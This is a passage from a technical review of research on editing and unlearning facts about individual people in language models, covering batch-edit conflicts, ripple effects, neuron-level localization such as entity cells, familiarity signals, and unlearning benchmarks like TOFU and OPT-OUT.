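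### Several edits to one person

Correcting a false story about someone may require several edits, and here the shared key causes a further problem. Suppose that MEMIT has to change both Velde's employer and her nationality in one batch. Both facts have the same key k, but they need different changes to its value, r₁ and r₂. Putting them into MEMIT's formula gives the actual change for her name:

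Δk = (r₁ + r₂) × c / (1 + 2c), where c = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

The fraction is always less than a half, so at best the value ends up midway between the two targets. If the new employer requires an increase of 10 in one component and the new nationality requires an increase of 10 in another, each component increases by at most 5. With n edits, each edit gets at most 1/n of the change it requires, except where the edits require the same change.

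*MEMIT-Merge* (2025) found roughly the pattern this predicts. When all the edits in a batch concerned one subject, MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with only two edits and fell below 50 per cent with ten. Batch size made almost no difference when the edits concerned different subjects.

Edits made one after another also conflict. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) assembled 22,064 possible edits to 4,503 subjects, including 592 people with almost ten edits each. With ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET, the first edit in a sequence survived much less well if the last one had the same subject. The keys for two facts about one subject had a cosine close to 1. In a separate test of MEMIT on GPT-J, Duan and colleagues kept the total number of edits fixed and varied how many concerned each subject. With more edits per subject, fewer edits worked,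 but neighbourhood scores and general fluency hardly changed, so the extra damage stayed within the person.

They found that fine-tuning and MEND were barely sensitive to whether edits shared a subject, though both edited less well overall. Zhang and colleagues tried batches of up to eight edits to one subject and found that MEND deteriorated badly. DiKE kept nearly all its edits in most of these tests and preserved more of the other facts than any other method. Since DiKE uses the same key for every fact about a subject, this suggests that changing only the relevant part of each value reduces the conflict.

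### Thousands of edits

As edits accumulate, the damage spreads beyond any one person. Part of the explanation is that the weights grow. In the simplified version of ROME that leaves out the covariance, each edit changes the squared size of the weight matrix (the sum of its squared entries) by

(|v_new|² − |v_old|²) / |k|²

so the matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) analyses edits of this form and predicts exponential growth, which its measurements confirm. In one layer of GPT-J, according to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), 10,000 unprotected edits increased the size of the matrix from 106 to 20,947. Weights that large can distort the output for almost any token, whether or not its key resembles an edited name.

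*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that one variant of MEMIT collapsed at around 6,000 edits, when the weights grew dramatically. At about the same time, the edits stopped working and the model could no longer tell positive film reviews from negative ones, a task unrelated to facts about people.

But the collapse is avoidable. In the same study, the model remained stable after 10,000 sequential edits when the editing method reproduced the result of a single large batch. The method in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* protects the directions in which the original weights are strongest, and it still worked on Llama 3 after 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) rescales each update using running statistics from earlier updates, which keeps the updates small and increasingly at right angles to one another. This approach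 works over sequences of around a million edits.

The collapse after a few thousand edits is therefore poor evidence that the facts were inseparable. Stability over many edits doesn't show that they are separable either, since a stable model could still get Velde's birthplace wrong whenever an edit changes her employer.

### Closeness inside the model

An edit to one person can also disturb facts that have no obvious connection with that person. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) discuss two types of ripple from earlier research: one affects other facts about the same entity, and the other affects facts close to the edited one in the model's hidden space. They argue that the first is a case of the second. If they are right, no boundary inside the model separates Velde's facts from other people's. An edit to Velde would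 disturb Velde's other facts most because they are the closest, and would disturb other people's facts less the farther away they are.

They tested this on a network of 30,319 facts from Wikidata. Even with the best existing editing method, 16.5 per cent of unrelated facts were badly affected. Methods differed widely. After 50 scattered edits, ROME had worsened the model's predictions of facts unconnected to the edited ones about 200 times as much as MEMIT had. Wang and colleagues also propose repairing the damage by finding the facts that changed most and retraining the model on them. This reduced the ripples by about 55 per cent compared with the best existing method, but it doesn't prevent the initial damage.

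In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) try to predict the damage before making an edit. Their score, CLaRE, is the cosine between two facts' subject representations, taken at the last of the layers that causal tracing identifies as important (layer 9 in Llama 3 8B). It only requires running the model on each fact up to that layer. GradSim, the earlier gradient-based measure, takes almost three times as long and needs over a million times as much storage per fact.

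To test the score, Baser and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models. They edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's output for the other changed. Across five editing methods, CLaRE's rank correlation with this change was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. Editing one fact hardly affected the other when the pair scored below about 0.7, but the effect increased steeply above that level.

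These correlations probably overstate how well the score tracks the effects. The researchers picked pairs that covered a wide range of effects, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain than with random pairs. For Llama 3, the paper's main results also give correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the overall shift in output, but a later analysis of the same pairs gives 0.62 to 0.71.

They then computed CLaRE for every pair in a collection of 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. Most pairs scored between 0.2 and 0.6. In GPT-J, the five facts with the most neighbours above 0.7 were all about film stars. Kate Winslet's citizenship had 1,257 such neighbours, and Audrey Hepburn's places of birth and death had 1,222 and 1,218. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88 per cent of its links joined facts about different subjects. Actors may be close together because their representations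 share so much content, such as words about films and awards.

If closeness predicts damage this well, separating one famous actor from another will be harder than separating an actor from a little-known engineer. But the counts are forecasts, because nobody edited Winslet's citizenship and checked all 1,257 facts. A high score does not always lead to damage. When the researchers changed Denmark's capital to London in GPT-2 XL, the probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital barely changed, despite a score of 0.88. Some of the other effects they call "minimal" are larger. For example, editing an award won by Norman Mailer changed the probability of Ernest Hemingway's citizenship by a factor of about three.

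CLaRE also cannot predict much about which of Hepburn's own facts an edit will disturb. It compares vectors at the end of the name, and these are almost the same for all facts about her, as the near-identical counts for her birth and death suggest. Predicting damage among facts about one person requires a method that also accounts for the relation, as DiKE's split does.

### Crowded neighbourhoods

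Huang and colleagues measured propagation and disturbance for the same edits, taken from RippleEdits. For each edit, they identified a set of facts that should change and a set that should not, then tested five methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed did so, and the model lost 64.7 per cent of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit caused the largest loss, at 71.2 per cent. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to help edits spread, had the best propagation (68.2 per cent) and the smallest loss (54.5 per cent), so better propagation need not mean more damage.

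Most facts that should stay the same are about the subject of the edit. After a change of US president, for example, the model should still know the country's capital and currency. The rate of loss is the number of facts the model knew before the edit and then lost, divided by all the facts tested, so the loss among facts it knew must have been at least as high. Yet on the same model, AlphaEdit lowered the FINE-KED score by only about 30 points. Neither figure reliably estimates how much a typical edit destroys, and because the studies used different questions, comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between them.

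Huang and colleagues measured how tightly the keys of the preserved facts cluster around their average, then divided the edits into thirds by this density. The most consistent pattern was that edits in the densest third caused the greatest loss of preserved facts, without a comparable improvement in propagation. A plausible reason is that an update which overlaps with one key in a tight cluster overlaps about equally with all the others.

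Closeness to the edit, which went with more damage to facts that should stay the same, had a less simple effect on propagation. Among facts that should change, those at a moderate distance did best, and very close ones could do worse if they needed different new values. This is the conflict between Velde's employer and her nationality again. If the edited matrix W′ has to turn k₁ into v₁ and k₂ into v₂, then

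|v₁ − v₂| ≤ ‖W′‖ × |k₁ − k₂|

where ‖W′‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Two nearly identical keys can have very different values only if the weights are very large.

These patterns are only correlations, but the researchers' method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), builds on them. It starts from a list of facts that should change and a list of facts that should not, and searches for all the new values together. With vᵢ for the new value of fact i, it minimises

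Σ −log P(new answer i | vᵢ) + 1.2 Σ (1 + dᵢ)|vᵢ − Wkᵢ|² + 0.9 Σ sᵢⱼ|vᵢ − vⱼ|²

The first sum makes the new answers likely. The second discourages large changes for fact i, especially when dᵢ, the highest cosine between its key and any preserved key, is large. The third discourages very different values for facts with similar keys, because sᵢⱼ is larger when the keys of facts i and j are closer. If the values still fail to produce the right answers, JNO does not make the edit. Otherwise, it writes the values with an update like AlphaEdit's.

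On 839 popular edits to Llama 3 8B, JNO answered 72.4 per cent of the relation specificity questions correctly, compared with 55.7 for AlphaEdit and 58.7 for the best competing method. JNO also propagated edits better, scoring 72.1 per cent on logical generalization compared with AlphaEdit's 60.5. However, 96.2 per cent of the edits themselves succeeded, down from 99.2. Without the penalty based on dᵢ, relation specificity fell to 56.1 per cent, so that penalty seems to provide most of the protection.

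JNO requires a list, made in advance, of what should change, and part of its propagation comes from editing the consequences directly. The rival methods received the same lists and edited the related facts as a batch, which may have put them at a disadvantage because several edits to one subject can interfere badly with each other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite list of neighbours can't guarantee the right result for facts outside it.

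### Crude tools or inseparable facts

No method here changed one fact about a person without disturbing some of that person's other facts. Even DiKE, which is designed to protect those facts, lost about an eighth of the correct answers on Llama 3. Locate-then-edit methods did better at preserving facts about other people. However, the risk of disturbing those facts seems to rise the closer the other people are to the edited person, and there is no sign of a boundary separating each person's facts from everyone else's.

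The damage to other facts may come from crude editing methods rather than from how the model stores facts. Damaging one fact while editing another does not show that the model stores the two together. Considerable evidence supports this explanation. Fine-tuning and ROME produced opposite patterns of damage in the same model. Adding three facts to ROME's search recovered nine points without changing the key, the layer or the model. Better control of the weights kept models stable over far more edits than the few thousand that had previously caused collapse.

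If an edit changed Velde's employer and what follows from it but left everything else intact, it would prove that those facts can be separated in that model. When an edit damages other facts, that proves only that one method failed to separate them. The same caution applies to unlearning, which also causes collateral damage.

Still, the reply can't be tested if every failure is blamed on the tool. DiKE had training data, an explicit objective and a separate target for each relation, and it still lost 15 points on places of birth and death. That is some evidence of real entanglement, meaning that the model uses shared directions for several facts about a person. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because DiKE still writes through the same key for all those facts. A fairer test would be an equally careful edit at a point where the model has already combined the name with the relation.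 If that edit also disturbed Velde's birthplace, it would be much harder to blame the tool.

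## Where knowledge of one person is stored

Editing alone can't establish how a model stores knowledge, so researchers have also looked inside models for the layers, neurons or weights that hold a given fact, a search they call localization.

### Gathering facts at the name

Geva and colleagues showed that early MLP layers gather facts at the last token of a name, and later attention layers extract the one needed. They also found that the name's tokens mostly did not contain these facts at the start. For GPT-2, they averaged the starting vectors of a name's tokens and converted the result into words. About 4 per cent of the fifty highest-ranking words were related to the subject, compared with close to half after the model had processed the name. When the researchers gave the later attention layers an unfinished vector for the name from an early layer, attention extracted the right answer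 up to 50 per cent less often.

Attention heads can hold links between a name and an answer, as well as extract what the MLP layers have gathered. When attention extracted the answer, the weights of a single head already linked part of the name to it in 30 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 39 per cent in GPT-J. In GPT-2 these links involved 150 heads, some of which held hundreds of them. Recalling that Joe Montana played football may therefore depend on both early MLP weights and an attention head that also holds links for many other subjects.

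The relative importance of MLP and attention layers differs between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models, but found that Qwen-type models rely more on attention. A finding about where one model stores a fact may therefore not apply to another.

### Athletes and their sports

Knowing which layers gather the facts is not enough to identify the weights that hold the facts about one person. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to identify those weights for one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They chose 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, completes sentences such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone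 is enough to identify the sport, so the model has to combine them.

Researchers removed parts of a model until only those needed to recall an athlete's sport remained. When a name is two tokens long, the first two attention layers move information about the first name to the surname's token. Five MLP layers then turn the sum of the two names' representations into a vector from which a linear classifier can identify the sport. The reduced model still named the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes.

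The next step was to explain what the five layers do, and here the researchers say that they mostly failed. They tested two simple designs:

- **Direct detection.** Some neurons respond only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and add "basketball" to the vector. In that case the neurons that write the sport should also be the ones that combine the names. But the inputs to these neurons already depended on the combination, so earlier neurons must have done part of the work.
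- **Hash and lookup.** The first few layers scramble each name into a code that is nearly unique but unrelated to any sport, and later layers look the code up. A classifier applied to the early layers should then do no better than chance on athletes it was not trained on. In fact its accuracy rose steadily through those layers.

The second result rules out only the pure form of hash and lookup. The researchers could neither prove nor refute a weaker form, and they had essentially given up after six or seven months of full-time work. The lookup involved several layers, and they could not locate it in particular neurons or even in a single layer.

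They suspect that there is no neat mechanism to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a model work out that George Brett plays baseball, so there is no general rule to learn, and training can produce any arrangement of weights that fits the facts. Using one neuron per athlete would be easy to understand but would waste neurons. Models seem instead to use overlapping combinations of neurons, which lets them represent more things than they have neurons. This is called superposition. If facts about people are stored this way, the neurons that hold one athlete's sport also help to hold the sports of others.

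The failure is only modest evidence for that conclusion. As the researchers point out, each of the five layers has about 10,000 neurons, far more than 1,500 facts can constrain. They also studied only sports, so their work can't show whether Michael Jordan's sport and birthplace depend on the same neurons.

### One neuron for one person

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that respond to one entity, such as a person, place or film, and they report something close to this seemingly wasteful arrangement. They called these neurons entity cells. The name alludes to an old idea in neuroscience that a brain might have one cell for recognising one's grandmother.

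A neuron here is one component of an MLP block's key, together with the weights that produce it and the vector it adds to the output. The block's output can be written as

v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + k₃w₃ + …

where kⱼ is how strongly neuron j responds and wⱼ is the fixed vector that it adds. To find the cell for Barack Obama, the researchers used prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The reputation of Barack Obama", and recorded every neuron's response at the last token of the name. They expressed each response as z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeded that neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts. Then they gave each neuron a stability score:

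S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The score favours neurons that respond strongly to Obama whatever the prompt is about. The attribute comes before the name in these prompts, so a neuron's response could vary with the attribute. A neuron that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1 scores 100, while one that averages 12 with a standard deviation of 6 scores 24.

The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the candidates for 99 per cent of 200 popular entities were in the first six layers, although the score does not favour early layers. The paper lists as a limitation that localization used only two prompts per entity. A neuron that by chance responded almost equally to both would get a very high score, so the ranking needs to be checked with experiments that change the neuron's activity.

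#### Reversing a cell

In the first experiment, the researchers multiplied a cell's response by a number that they lowered from 1 to −3. They scored recall on a scale where 1 is the model's normal performance and the lower reference point is its performance on unfamiliar names. When they multiplied the Obama cell's response by −3, recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The model could still continue the text fluently.

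Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 is a stronger intervention than switching the neuron off. Multiplying by zero would remove the contribution kⱼwⱼ, but multiplying by −3 replaces it with −3kⱼwⱼ, a change four times as large. The result shows that pushing the vector away from whatever marks Obama disrupts recall about him. It does not show that recall would fail if the neuron were simply removed, although the paper calls this a test of necessity.

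Reversal had a specific effect of this kind for 131 of the 200 entities. People passed less often than places, organisations and other entities (26 of 48, compared with 105 of 152). The cells for some famous people failed, including those for Mark Twain, George Washington and Elizabeth II. The 48 "people" also include gods and legendary figures, such as Thor, Krishna and King Arthur.

#### Activating a cell

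The second experiment tested whether a cell could make the model recall facts about someone the question did not name. The researchers replaced the name with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then set the Obama cell to a value based on its response to Obama's name. The model passed if the first token of a correct answer was among its five most probable next tokens.

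Even with the real name in the question, the model passed only 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities. On those 109, activating the right neuron gave a pass rate of 63.3 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for the average vector alone and 1.8 per cent for activating a different entity's neuron. Adding more neurons hardly helped, as one neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities and the larger set worked for 42.

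The gap between 63.3 and 1.8 per cent is too large to dismiss, but the 63.3 per cent is probably inflated, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best result.

#### Other names and other models

Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "Paris" written in several scripts also led to a single neuron of its own. This suggests that a neuron can respond to an identity and not just to a string of letters. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities.

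Other model families gave much weaker results:

| Model | Cells that passed the reversal test (of 200) | Of those, entities where activation worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo, reversing a cell also reduced recall about the control entity. Qwen3-8B, a newer relative of Qwen2.5, had candidate cells in its early layers too, but experiments on them gave less clear results.

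Even in Qwen2.5, some neurons respond to more than one entity. The paper lists the same neuron for Troy and Helen of Troy, and another for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured responses at the last token of the name, so these neurons may respond partly to the word "Troy" or "Madrid". Trump is an easy comparison for the Obama neuron because the two names have no words in common. Michelle Obama would be a harder comparison because her name also ends in "Obama".

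The study also covers only popular entities. Qwen2.5-7B has about 19,000 neurons per layer, or roughly 114,000 in the first six layers. Its training text names far more people and things than that, so they can't each have their own early neuron. Knowledge of someone as obscure as Nora Velde more likely depends on a combination of shared neurons.

### An access point is not a store

A neuron can be necessary for retrieving facts without storing them, so the Obama cell may not contain the model's facts about Obama. Suppose Velde did have her own cell, and the weights for her employer, birthplace and languages were also used for thousands of other people. Reversing her cell would make the facts about her seem lost, although none of those shared weights had changed.

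Getting the right answer by activating a cell also doesn't show where the fact is stored. The vector the cell adds might already contain the name of Obama's wife, or it might only identify Obama, with later layers supplying her name. One could test this by disabling the later MLP layers after activating the cell and checking whether the model still answers correctly.

Yona and colleagues favour the second interpretation. They describe the cells as anchors that "gate access to distributed factual circuits", and do not claim that the cells are the only mechanism. This interpretation would fit the finding that Qwen-type models rely heavily on attention for recall, because an early neuron could identify the person while attention weights stored some of the facts.

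Entity cells are good evidence that one model can access its knowledge of some famous people through separate routes, but much weaker evidence that it stores those people's facts separately. They can't be used to separate Obama's birthplace from his job, because the researchers chose his cell for responding to his name regardless of the attribute. Locate-then-edit methods also act through the name, and they preserve other people's facts better than the edited person's other facts.

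### Names the model recognises

A model can also fail to use facts it has stored about a person because it treats the name as unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals for familiarity in two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, which expresses a model's vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. They tested basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted each as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

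For each direction, the researchers subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. Some directions responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four types of entity. One direction responded to "Michael Joordan" but not "Michael Jordan", and to the invented film "20 Angry Men" but not "12 Angry Men".

They then added these directions to the vector at the end of a name. In the smaller model, adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the ones already there, so the model may respond less strongly in ordinary use. But changing the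 weights so that no part of the model could write the "unknown" direction also greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence that the model normally uses it.

Part of the effect comes from the attention heads that extract facts from a name. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention to known names. The subject representation could therefore still contain the facts even though the model did not extract them.

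Later work separates recognising a name from knowing anything accurate about the person. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models called Bielik about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A simple measure of how widely activity was spread across neurons, taken before the model began to answer, distinguished famous names from invented ones. Given one of each at random, the measure would rank them correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

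All four models carried a clear signal that a name was unfamiliar, even the smallest, which had 1.5 billion weights and gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes. The largest, with 11 billion weights, gave fully correct answers about 19. Yet the signal almost never led them to decline a question. They did so only twice in 2,520 responses about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

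A model's familiarity signal can also vary by degree. Brzezinka's follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), compared 1,200 real Polish entities with 240 invented ones in twelve models. In models trained heavily on Polish text, the signal rose with an entity's Wikipedia page views. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, it separated real names from invented ones but hardly varied with popularity. Changing the signal in Gemma 4 12B raised its refusal rate from 24 to 100 per cent for well-known entities and lowered it from 73 per cent to zero for unknown ones.

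Unlike an entity cell, a familiarity signal is shared by many names. This is another reason to treat an answer like "I don't know who that is" with caution. A method meant to erase the facts about Velde could succeed on every direct question just by making her name look unfamiliar, without removing those facts from the model.

### Does the location show where to edit?

Locate-then-edit methods assume that the best place to change a fact is the place that stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, the study used causal tracing to measure how much each layer's MLP output contributed to the right answer. It then edited the fact at different layers and measured success as

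(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

Contrary to the assumption, edits did not generally work better at the layers where tracing had found the fact. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised that to 94.8 per cent.

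These figures should be interpreted carefully because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict apart from the failure at that layer. But the study also tested MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, as well as other goals, such as erasing a fact or making it more probable. Across these methods and goals, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Although much of the variation remained unexplained, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

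The proposed explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. If so, an edit at one layer can override information the model has built up at others. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that there are alternative routes to the same fact, and it means a successful edit may leave the old fact in place. Tracing is still useful for showing where information about a fact passes through the model, and it correctly identified the last token of the name as a good place to intervene, but it does not necessarily show which weights to change.

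The same doubt applies to unlearning. Many methods try to protect a model's other knowledge by changing only the weights that seem to hold the target. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this idea in controlled experiments that compared how much of the target was removed with how much other knowledge was kept. They concluded that finding and changing specific weights does not in itself make removal effective.

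Guo and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the problem is partly how researchers choose the location. Causal tracing favours components with a strong effect on the output, which may include those that only extract a fact. If unlearning disables the extraction, the fact is still in the model's vectors and someone could recover it another way. The researchers therefore followed the athlete study in finding the MLP layers where a classifier could first read an athlete's sport, and changed only those layers. On sports facts and on CounterFact, this removed knowledge more robustly across different ways of asking, made it harder to restore by further training, and had fewer side effects than changing other weights.

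The two sides partly measure different things. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* mainly tested whether a new answer replaced the old one, and an edit can achieve that by overriding the fact from almost anywhere. *Mechanistic Unlearning* tested whether the old fact stayed removed under other questions and further training, and location could matter much more for that. This difference doesn't resolve the conflict with Lee and colleagues, who also studied removal. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) says the tension in unlearning carried over from editing, and asks whether the choice of weights should change after unlearning has begun.

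Nobody knows where a fact is stored in an ordinary trained model, so if localized unlearning fails, the reason could be that location doesn't matter or that the researchers targeted the wrong weights. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if the location is known from the start. The *LACUNA* (2026) testbed meets this condition because researchers choose which weights will hold the knowledge before the model learns it.

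## Removing a whole person and the damage to other knowledge

Changing Nora Velde's employer alters one triple. Removing her requires suppressing everything the model has learned about her, including facts nobody has listed, without changing what it has learned about her colleagues, her employer or Rotterdam.

### How unlearning works

Most methods start from two collections of questions and answers. The forget set covers what the model should lose, such as where Velde was born and whom she works for. The retain set is a sample of the model's other knowledge, since nobody can list all of it. The developer then trains the model further to make the answers in the forget set less likely.

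Three objectives are especially common. Let p be the probability that the model gives the recorded answer to a question, and p₀ the same probability before unlearning. Each method adjusts the weights to make its own L as small as possible:

- Gradient ascent: L = mean over forget set of log p
- Gradient difference: L = (mean over forget set of log p) − (mean over retain set of log p)
- Negative preference optimization (NPO): L = (2/β) × mean over forget set of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

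Ordinary training lowers −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer, and gradient ascent raises it. The weakness of gradient ascent is that −log p has no upper limit, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Cutting p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million raises −log p as much as cutting it from certainty to 1 in 100. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to try to offset the damage to other knowledge.

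NPO's downward push on log p weakens as the model forgets. With β = 1, the push starts as strong as gradient ascent's, then falls to 18 per cent of that strength when p is a tenth of p₀ and to 2 per cent when p is a hundredth of p₀. A smaller β makes the push weaken more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know" to the questions in the forget set. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by making a refusal more likely relative to the true answer.

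### What counts as a neighbour

Researchers look for damage close to the target by testing the model on neighbours, meaning knowledge outside the forget set that unlearning seems likely to affect. The main benchmarks differ in how their neighbours are chosen.

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 profiles and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The other invented authors are the closest neighbours to those being forgotten, followed by real authors and then general facts about the world. Because the model learns these facts only from the profiles, researchers can also train a second model without the forgotten authors' profiles and test statistically whether the unlearned model differs from it.

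One of TOFU's measures, the truth ratio, divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right one. It can show that a model that no longer gives the right answer still assigns it a higher probability than the wrong ones. Maini and colleagues tried four methods, but none unlearned the authors effectively, and they found it hard to remove the forget set without damaging other knowledge. They designed TOFU to resemble removing a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, and they expect such people to be easier to remove than presidents or pop stars.

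Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *OPT-OUT*, used real targets, 20 of them, taken from Wikipedia's most popular pages. Each has ten neighbours, all of them people whose pages link to the target's page and receive a link back. Some neighbours belong to several targets, which leaves 144 different people. GPT-4o turned the pages into an average of 647 questions and answers per page. The Opt-Out method combines NPO with training on the retain set, and adds a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with higher scores better in every column:

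| Method | Forget quality | Retain quality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 45.5 | 51.2 | 68.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 70.9 | 0.0 | 33.9 |
| NPO | 89.7 | 0.0 | 36.3 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 77.1 | 45.7 | 60.7 |
| NPO with retain set | 82.6 | 46.6 | 62.5 |
| Opt-Out | 87.8 | 46.6 | 63.2 |

Without a retain set, even NPO made the model unusable. Retain quality is a harmonic mean of six measures, so one measure near zero pulls the whole score close to zero, and a model can score zero while keeping knowledge of some neighbours. Opt-Out removed more of the target knowledge than any other method that left the model usable, but it lowered both retain quality and MMLU by about five points. Because retain quality combines results on the linked people and on general instructions, we can't tell from it which of the two fell more.

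Requiring links in both directions also leaves out some obvious neighbours. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) gives the example of the historian Benedetto Varchi, who was born in Florence. His Wikipedia page links to the city's page, but the city's page doesn't link back, so Florence would not count as a neighbour.

RWKU, a benchmark from 2024, covers 200 famous people and also tests knowledge closely related to them. It tests what a model knows about each person with ordinary questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, and adversarial prompts designed to draw out the knowledge. Bushipaka and colleagues object that a pretrained model has learned so much about such celebrities that removing them is impractical, and that realistic removal requests would come from people with a moderate online presence.

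Unlike the others, *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) removes single facts instead of whole people. It draws the facts from knowledge graphs, mainly Wikidata. The neighbours the model should keep are other facts about the same subject. If it has to forget that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, for instance, it should keep his connection with Germany. The benchmark accepts such a fact only if its relation belongs to a different family and its object is more than three steps from the forgotten one, so that the model can't use it to work out the answer.

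On Llama 3 8B, NPO scored 64 per cent for suppressing answers to direct questions but 41 per cent for questions that reach the same fact through a chain. Dahal and colleagues propose a method called NEDS, which combines NPO with training on ten related facts. NEDS scored 100 per cent on both kinds of question, but only 73 per cent when the question was reversed. It lowered the score for the subject's other facts from 73 to 70 per cent, while AlphaEdit lowered it to 51. NPO raised it to 94, so the score evidently measures something besides preservation. Even after NEDS, the model's probabilities separated forgotten facts from retained ones with a score of only 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

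*GONE* is therefore relevant to whether one fact about a person can be separated from other facts about them, while the other benchmarks are better suited to testing whether knowledge of one person can be separated from knowledge of other people and from general knowledge.

### Forgetting the questions instead of the person

In TOFU, the forget set contains everything the model learned about an author. A developer asked to remove a real person has no such list. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), Ma, Feng and colleagues tested how much the missing list matters. They had a model write questions about a TOFU author, answer them, and keep the answers that it repeatedly confirmed. They compared unlearning from 20 of these question-answer pairs with unlearning from TOFU's complete list of 20.

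Unlearning with NPO and a retain set cut the average probability of the true answers in Llama 2 7B from 0.99 to 0.03 when it used the complete list, but only to 0.51 when it used the list the model had written itself. TOFU's statistical test gave a forget quality of 0.53 for the complete list and 0.09 for the model's own list. These p-values indicate how hard it is to distinguish the model from one that never saw the author, not how much the model still knows about the author. The probabilities are clearer evidence that the model forgot mainly the questions used for unlearning.

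The incomplete list also did more damage to the model's other knowledge. With the complete list, the model's score on real authors fell by 3 per cent and its score on world facts by less than 1 per cent. With the incomplete list, which the model had written itself, the scores fell by 23 and 13 per cent. When Ma and colleagues replaced some of the model's pairs with pairs from the complete list, the model forgot more under most methods, while its other abilities stayed about the same. Adding more of the model's own questions also increased forgetting, but it damaged other abilities under every method except refusal training.

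Refusal training had a different fault, because it mainly taught the model to refuse. The model stopped writing the true answers, but still gave them an average probability of 0.35 and could pick the right answer out of several alternatives about half the time.

Ma and colleagues also found that models lose knowledge of authors learned through fine-tuning more easily than knowledge of people from their original training. TOFU may therefore make removing a real person look easier than it is.

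The forget set matters just as much for real people. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, start from nothing but the person's name. Their system, MAGE, repeatedly asks the model about the person, maps what it recalls, and turns the map into forget questions. They ran NPO on RWKU with forget sets from four sources. Scores are out of 100, and for the target lower is better:

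| Source of the forget set | Target | Neighbours | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 67.8 | 69.0 | 42.4 | 40.6 |
| Questions from the model, asked directly | 68.4 | 67.9 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
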